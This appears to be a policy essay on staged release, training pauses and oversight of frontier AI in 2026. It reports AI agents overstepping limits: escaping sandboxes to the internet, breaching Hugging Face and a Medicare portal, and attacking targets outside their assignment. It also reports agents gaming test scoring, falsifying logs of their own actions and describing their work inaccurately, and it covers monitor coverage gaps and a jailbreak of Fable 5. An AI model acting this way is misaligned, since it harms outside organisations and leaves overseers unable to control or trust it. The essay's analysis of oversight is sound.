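The expert-task scores come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the May results from AISI. Ten runs are too few to rank the models on the company network, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successful runs about a quarter of the time. The results on the industrial system are better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was ahead, though the two tests took place at different times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated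 networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected target.

OpenAI can also block dangerous requests, so a rival having a similar model does not mean attackers have one. Models that anyone can download are harder to control. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 at some long tasks. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could now run capable hacking agents unobserved while most defenders still lacked access to Mythos. But GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute for Mythos Preview. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, which would put a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. In July, NIST's *UK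 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, was still well below the newest frontier models.

GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, tried a staged release that summer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights of its next model for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. If defenders take six months on average to put protections in place after getting access, as in one of the earlier examples, a two-week window gives them about a 7% chance of finishing in time. Two weeks may still be enough to find a reason not to publish the weights.

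The clearest sign that the defenders' advantage had shrunk is that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious weaknesses 30 days after reporting them instead of 90. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different people are increasingly finding the same weaknesses, so Anthropic no longer expects one to stay private for months. Anthropic also admits that some serious reports passed the old deadline unpublished, and is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Google's security researchers are shortening their deadlines too. One critic, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

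### General release with the cyber functions blocked

Early in June Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for the general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Such safeguards would have to stop attackers without stopping defenders. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two new models. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that Claude Fable 5 went to the public with guardrails, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved organisations.

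Anthropic had not found a way to block cyberattacks without also blocking some defensive work, so Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work, which could serve either purpose. This protected the public from some misuse, but an ordinary hospital's security team also lost these functions unless it got approval.

The general release came nine weeks after the original announcement, and the US government soon suspended access to both models. Eighteen days before the release, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 weaknesses. Without Fable 5's blocks, attackers could have had a similar model while nearly all the reported weaknesses were still unpatched. The blocks therefore did more to protect open-source software than the nine-week delay did.

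Anthropic then widened access in steps. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers received a list of weaknesses and suggested patches but could not question the model directly, which made the model harder to steer towards an attack. In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a system with three levels of access, and tested the filters for each level on Claude Opus 5.5 in a test of 50 attempts at simulated multi-stage attacks.

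| Level of access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General users | 50 | 0 |
| Approved defenders | 46 | 4 |
| Organisations approved to test security by simulating attacks | 0 | 34 |

These figures, which Help Net Security reports, are the best direct evidence that the restrictions reduce exposure. The model could complete most of the attacks, and the filters stopped every attempt by a general user. But the company ran the test itself, and the test measures how the filters respond to the prompts in the benchmark. A determined attacker can rephrase a request hundreds of times, so even a 1% failure rate might let one through.

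In April Anthropic described a temporary head start, but under the October levels general users now have models of the same class and may never get all their cyber functions. The restriction can therefore keep protecting people after the head start ends, as long as attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.

### Attacks before and after

None of these figures shows whether fewer attacks succeeded. The closest thing to independent evidence is VulnCheck's list of 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of them, which Garrity takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But there would also be few known attacks if maintainers fixed the vulnerabilities before attackers found them, or if victims had not yet noticed the attacks. The list also omits most of what the partners found privately, and an attacker with a strong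 model could exploit vulnerabilities that aren't on it.

Sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but had a much more ordinary launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses this argument. A quiet launch counts against the most alarming predictions, but as evidence it has the same limitation as the quiet months after GPT-2, especially since GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards.

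Comparing the first partners with those that joined eight weeks later would be a better test of whether early access prevented attacks than counting attacks before and after April. If early access worked, the first group should have had fewer successful attacks during those eight weeks, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose both groups, but it would measure harm rather than patches. A before-and-after count would also reflect other changes in 2026. According to ITPro, the number of weaknesses people discovered that year had passed 100,000 by November, more than double the total for 2025, and many companies released stronger models during the year.

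### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, with certain functions restricted. The model went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to relax the restrictions for more defenders later.

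Giving the first organisations access only a few days before the public allows enough time to catch faults that appear immediately, but hardly enough for defenders to repair much software. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come from the refusals. There is little evidence yet of how well they work outside tests, and no public count of what the testers have repaired, so Astra's release is harder to judge than Project Glasswing.

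When AISI tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29% of simulated runs. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Choosing users carefully does not prevent such attacks, because the model may carry one out while working for a trustworthy defender. They can also happen inside the company before the first stage of any release.

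## Pauses at AI companies and Italy's block on ChatGPT

In a letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. The pause never took place, and no government imposed a moratorium. Over the next six months, Google released PaLM 2, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company.

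Some laboratories may still have done roughly what the letter asked. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI could therefore have agreed to the pause and carried on much as before. Nobody stopped work to write the shared safety protocols, so nothing that happened in those months is evidence about what a pause would do.

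### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Within days of the letter, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT, though for privacy reasons. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, did not tell people it was doing so, and had no way of keeping out children under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, and restored it on 28 April after the Garante published a list of conditions.

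By then OpenAI had publicly explained how it used personal data in training, given people in Europe a form for objecting to that use, and let them ask it to delete false statements about them. Users in Italy had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The block almost certainly caused these changes or brought them forward, because the regulator had listed its demands and OpenAI acted within weeks.

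None of this changed the model. ChatGPT came back with the same training data, and a 12-year-old could still get access by lying about their age. In December 2024, almost 20 months after the service returned, the Garante found that OpenAI had lacked an adequate legal basis for training on personal data. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

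The block is also a natural experiment, because it cut off programmers in Italy overnight but not those in similar countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

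Workarounds probably explain much of the recovery. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted average of other countries that resembled it before the block, and found a significant rise in the use of tools for getting around internet restrictions. A programmer in Milan could use such a tool to appear to be in another country and keep using ChatGPT. Others may have switched to a different assistant.

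The 50% figure is less dependable. Kreitmeir and Raschky extended the study to over 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A result that changes this much with a larger sample is weak evidence of what a ban does to output. The evidence that programmers worked around the block, which they could do from home, is more believable. It agrees with the handgun studies, in which waiting periods had the most effect far from states without them.

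Italy's order blocked access to a finished product while OpenAI kept developing the next one. Almost all the evidence about stopping development comes from 2026.

### A model that kept trying

During limited internal use that year, OpenAI's staff found that a model built to work alone for very long periods kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one task in which the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. It instead got past a block on outside access and posted them in a public code repository, as the benchmark's rules called for. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. The leak revealed a faster way to train a small language model and did no obvious harm, but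 stopping the model could not undo it once the results were public.

After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused internal access. Its staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions and can halt them. When they reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This was a fairly easy test, because the staff had designed the safeguards around the same incidents. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported no serious evasion.

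The pause seems to have worked for this model. It began because of observed behaviour and ended after repairs aimed at that behaviour. It also depended on a form of staged release, because the company's usual tests had missed the problem and only a trial with a few staff revealed it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators worked out that other OpenAI models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, which Commey cites as a case of safeguards hindering defenders.

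OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several models' hacking ability. The models acted as agents, using software tools on their own to complete a task. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it ran the test without many of the safeguards that protect its customers. The agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

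Many of the agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they believed the scoring required more. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days without any effect on their scores.

OpenAI had already stopped the tests once that month, without success. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July problems didn't know how significant this was. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team thought it was dealing with an outage and a security hole, so it closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were in contact with each other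 again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face. A longer stop would have helped only if somebody had used it to connect the crash with what the other team saw in May.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but its researchers had already studied this incident and improved their monitoring of this behaviour, and detecting a new kind of misbehaviour will be harder.

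### Two weeks without training

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service in which agents ran code during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some work soon restarted under tighter security, but RL training on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. OpenAI announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), probably after the two weeks had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. That is true of training, though the company had already halted its staff's use of the long-running model.

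OpenAI had a second reason for caution by 7 August, when it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It suspended the Astra work that did not meet new security standards and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|
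| Internal use of the long-running model | some weeks before 20 July | tests based on its failures, further training, monitoring of whole sessions |
| RL training on the latest models for release, from about 20 July | after two weeks | stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more attacks on its own defences |
| The largest planned RL run | 28 August | new security and safety requirements, with smaller runs first |
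| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, September | 1 October | two new blocking controls, no internet access, repaired software |

For the isolation work, OpenAI moved code written by models into more strongly sealed environments. It separated risky work from the internet so that breaking into one service would no longer be enough to get out. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

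The change in monitoring was at least as important. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and coding agents it thought most dangerous, which did not include the July tests. It now monitors every RL run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August it has also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If one of these systems flags a likely breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

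OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the inference (running a trained model) it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, this leaves about 83% of the capacity (1/1.2) for the work itself, equivalent to losing two months a year. The monitoring therefore slows the work it covers considerably more than the two-week pause did, and it has no end date.

The restrictions on Astra slowed the company as a whole much less than they slowed Astra. Help Net Security reports that in the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59%, while the power assigned to other models rose by about 17%, offsetting most of the drop. If "most" means at least half, OpenAI's total fell by no more than 11%. In Gan's model, what a laboratory does with freed computing power matters at least as much as whether it pauses. OpenAI moved safety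 and alignment work to the new environments first, so some of the freed computing power may have gone to safety research, but the company has not published a breakdown.

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers added forbidden targets to the hardest tasks from the July test and made them reachable. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But in the AI Security Institute's simulations, an earlier version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than Sol did. Astra may have improved between the two versions, or it may behave well mainly in situations like those OpenAI anticipated. Even if the improvement is general, the pause explains only part of it, since OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects that would presumably have continued anyway.

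### The escape in September

Another agent reached the internet during training 23 days after the large run restarted. NDTV dates this incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's report, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, gives 20 September. In its October statement, OpenAI also counted 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*, so NDTV's date is probably a mistake.

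The agent's task was to identify somebody from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the restrictions and sent 18 questions to a public chatbot. An alert reached a human reviewer. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, although the rule OpenAI had announced in August allowed 30 minutes.

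OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second seems to have held, but detection is of limited use if nobody is sure who should act on it. The company also says its training already penalised this behaviour correctly, so the penalty alone was not enough to prevent it. OpenAI permanently stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. Because this wider pause came later, most of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

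OpenAI's work during the summer pause appears to have done more to limit what an escape could lead to than to prevent one. The company had spent weeks on isolation, at what it called great cost, and an agent still got out in September, so the pause could reasonably be called a failure. But the September escape was much smaller than the one in July. The July agents regained internet access on the 8th, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came on the 19th, after they had broken into another company. In September one agent asked a chatbot some questions, and staff ended the run within hours of acknowledging the alert. The comparison isn't clean, because the July agents were taking a hacking test and the September agent was doing research on the web.

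It's also unclear how much of that work required a pause. OpenAI would surely have improved its security anyway after its models hacked another company. Stopping training kept capable models from running in weak environments while engineers repaired those environments, and it let the company move staff to security, safety and alignment. Comparing the models before and after the pause doesn't measure either of these real advantages.

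### What the second pause found

In September OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services, and used them to leave their sealed environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, barred frontier training from the internet and resumed on 1 October.

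This is some of the best evidence that a pause can produce a specific result. The agents found routes that the summer's hardening and testing had missed, and engineers closed them before training restarted. The search also modestly supports Amodei's view that researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023, because a 2023 model could not have carried it out. The agents might have been able to search while training continued, but the models in training would then have had access to every route not yet closed.

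People outside OpenAI benefited too. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI warned them. Without the warning, users might have kept running the old version for months.

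Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, which ran the tests, chose what to publish and decided when the pause should end. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, and by late October they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number depends on how hard the company has looked as well as how often its agents misbehaved, so better monitoring may make its record look worse for a while.

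A short period without escapes would not show whether the repairs worked. The escapes of 8 July and 20 September were 74 days apart. If escapes happened at random, on average once every 74 days, and the September repairs achieved nothing, the chance of none in the 22 days between the restart and OpenAI's statement of 23 October would be *e*^(−22/74), or 74%. It would take more than seven months without an escape to bring that chance below 5%, and by then OpenAI will probably be training more capable models in different environments.

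### Stops at Anthropic

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause. But Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Some of its training may therefore already have been on hold when it expressed confidence in its guardrails.

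Both companies stopped only the work that seemed most dangerous, and both did so after models under test had attacked real organisations. Axios noted at the time that neither company was stopping altogether, and that the leading developers had settled on the milder word "pacing".

In June, the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 soon after their release. Like the Garante's order, this stopped people from using finished models. Business customers were scanning their code with Mythos 5 by August, so the suspension was fairly short. It affected more than timing only if Anthropic had to change the models or their safeguards before access returned. The Garante published its conditions, so anyone could check what OpenAI had done to meet them.

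### Promises to pause

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's promise, in its Preparedness Framework, to halt development at the Critical level until its safeguards caught up. OpenAI partly kept the promise. It acted cautiously by restricting work on Astra on 7 August, when it only suspected that the model was Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. But OpenAI continued Astra training and evaluations that met the new security standards, and it restarted the large run for future versions on 28 August. Four days later it announced in a single document that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, so the same company judged both whether the danger required a halt and whether it had done enough to end one.

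The two-week training pause did not result from this promise, at least at first. Training stopped more than two weeks before OpenAI's finding about Astra. Fortune reports OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically, but the company later described the pause as a response to the attack. OpenAI says it acted on its looser commitment to slow or stop whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. An accident thus led to a broader stop in training than a threshold set in advance did.

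*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and it was unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Several measured their own risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and cover only the companies' documents, not their conduct. A company can do more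 than it has promised, as OpenAI arguably did in July, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

A company can also change a promise to pause before having to keep it. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but Axios reports that it rolled this back in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

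Gan's two-country scenario only partly supports this argument. In it, when the leading country alone paused for a year and spent the time on safety research, the global risk still fell, though only slightly if the danger lasted until both countries had finished. Gan's leader started six months ahead, and a country with no lead would do worse. But a developer can rarely be sure how far ahead it is, so a condition of this kind lets it argue against pausing at almost any time.

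Some laws now refer to these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A court could find a violation much more easily if a company had promised to stop at a definite threshold than if it had promised to consider stopping where appropriate. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, unless it also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain.

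## Mandatory review of AI models and incidents

OpenAI alone decided when to restrict and resume work on Astra. A law can transfer part of that decision to someone outside the company, but most laws that people call AI oversight transfer very little of it.

### Reporting, investigating, auditing, approving

Under a duty to report incidents, a company must tell an authority, or the people affected, that something went wrong. Reporting doesn't delay a model's release, but the recipient may be able to fix a weakness or warn others. Under a duty to investigate, someone must find out why the incident happened, as accident boards do after a plane crash. This makes the next system safer only if someone acts on the findings. Under a duty to be audited, a company must let outsiders check its systems and claims, usually on a schedule and whether or not there has been an accident. Under a duty to wait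 for approval, a company must keep a model off the market until an official approves it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Can an official stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | in force | publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | no |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect in January 2027 | similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | no |
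| Illinois' SB 315 | enacted | safety duties for developers of frontier models | no |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | in force for general-purpose models | assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | not beforehand, but the EU can have a model restricted or recalled |
| China's security assessment | in force since 2023 | pass an assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public | yes |

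Only the Chinese rule makes the developer of a general-purpose chatbot wait for permission. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice send regulators a safety report when they release a model, but they don't have to wait for a reply. From December 2027, the EU Act will require a check before sale for AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, though in most cases the company will do the check itself.

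The American state laws mainly make developers produce documents. California's duty to report critical incidents is also narrow, because an incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk to count. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is not a law, and nobody can sue or fine the companies for breaking these promises.

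### An order that took two models offline

The clearest case of a government changing a frontier model's safeguards came from export law, which wasn't written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

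Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The suspension therefore affected the model's safeguards as well as when it was available.

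It is much less clear that it made anyone safer. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says that older models, including its competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but other researchers could check it fairly easily. If Anthropic is right, an attacker had plenty of substitutes and the new classifier blocked very little that was dangerous. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

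Anthropic would probably have blocked the technique even without the order, since it updates its classifiers whenever it learns of new ways around them, and it could have done so while the model stayed online. The order may have a more lasting effect on later models. Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default."

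### Permission in China and delays in Europe

China's approval rule has delayed releases. Baidu offered its chatbot Ernie Bot by invitation in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, when the government approved the first group of chatbots. The review can also change a model's answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. One developer told the Financial Times that year that its model at first failed for unclear reasons and passed only after months of adjustment.

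Many of the questions concern politics, however, and a model can learn to avoid criticising the government without becoming less useful to a hacker. The rule also covers only services for the Chinese public, not research or internal use. It therefore shows that a government can make AI companies wait for permission and change their products, but it provides little evidence about whether a review can prevent the dangers people fear from frontier models.

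In Europe, privacy regulators have had a similar power in practice. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023, but postponed the EU launch after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not seen the required assessment of privacy risks. Google launched Bard in the EU that July, with fuller explanations and more controls for users. In 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the same regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. It launched a more limited version in March 2025. As with Italy's block on ChatGPT, the regulators got companies to change how they handled personal data, but they weren't trying to find out whether the models had dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone attack a power station.

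### Outside investigators at OpenAI

The most detailed outside reviews of a frontier developer so far were voluntary. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

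Some agents also worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all minor. Any later reviewer would rely on the same kind of record, so this may be the most worrying finding for anyone designing a review system.

The investigators took no payment and could not order OpenAI to do anything. Their remit did not cover its planned repairs or earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Their work gave the public an account that didn't come only from the company, and OpenAI drew on it for its own report. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents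 as agents become more capable.

METR wants investigators to have much more access so they can find the causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, they would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Few companies would volunteer all of that after an embarrassing accident, which is a good argument for requiring it by law.

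METR and Redwood also carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only 75–94% of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, which left 6–25% outside the system. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, so the eligible share has probably risen since.

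OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses. METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs when they published a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. No second team has yet repeated any of the reviewers' work, as one did with some of the auditors' measurements in the Gujarat audit experiment. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

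The terms have since improved. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed but not object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI could also decline to renew the agreements, which gives assessors who want to return some reason to soften their criticism.

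### The breach at Medicare

An investigation can begin only after somebody learns of an incident. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's internal agents, researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patients' records. The dates below come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

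| Event | Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | by 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | at least 29 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 5 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 |

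The portal stayed online with the weakness for 88 days after the break-in. If OpenAI had been required to notify the agency that owned it within three days of recording the breach, and the agency had reacted as fast as it did in September, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August, 26 days earlier but still about two months after the break-in. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, and so before a reporting deadline would have started. Live monitoring would have saved more time than a deadline, but would also have cost much more.

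It also matters where a report is sent. OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for a day and a half. California's law would probably not have helped, because the breach injured no one and hardly posed a catastrophic risk. Even if OpenAI had reported it to Californian officials, they would still have had to pass the report to the people who ran the portal.

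OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited to report the breach because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He apologised and said it had learned to notify people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notification, extra monitoring during training and a review of agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company was then spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents. A regulator could hardly afford such a search, so it has to rely on the company to do it.

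The inquiry also influenced policy. On 10 November the Australian government announced plans to require frontier AI companies to accept independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce both duties. The inquiry's final report supports this and recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access". It also proposes barring regulators from punishing a company on the basis of information about unauthorised activity that it must legally disclose, though they could still investigate on their own. This is a sensible response to a problem that came up in the research on debriefs, where people share less when they expect punishment. But Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the recommendations don't change the law. So far Australia has an apology, some promises from OpenAI and a plan for legislation.

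### The model OpenAI did not release

A review inside OpenAI had a larger effect on a release than any of these outside reviews. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and described its actions inaccurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

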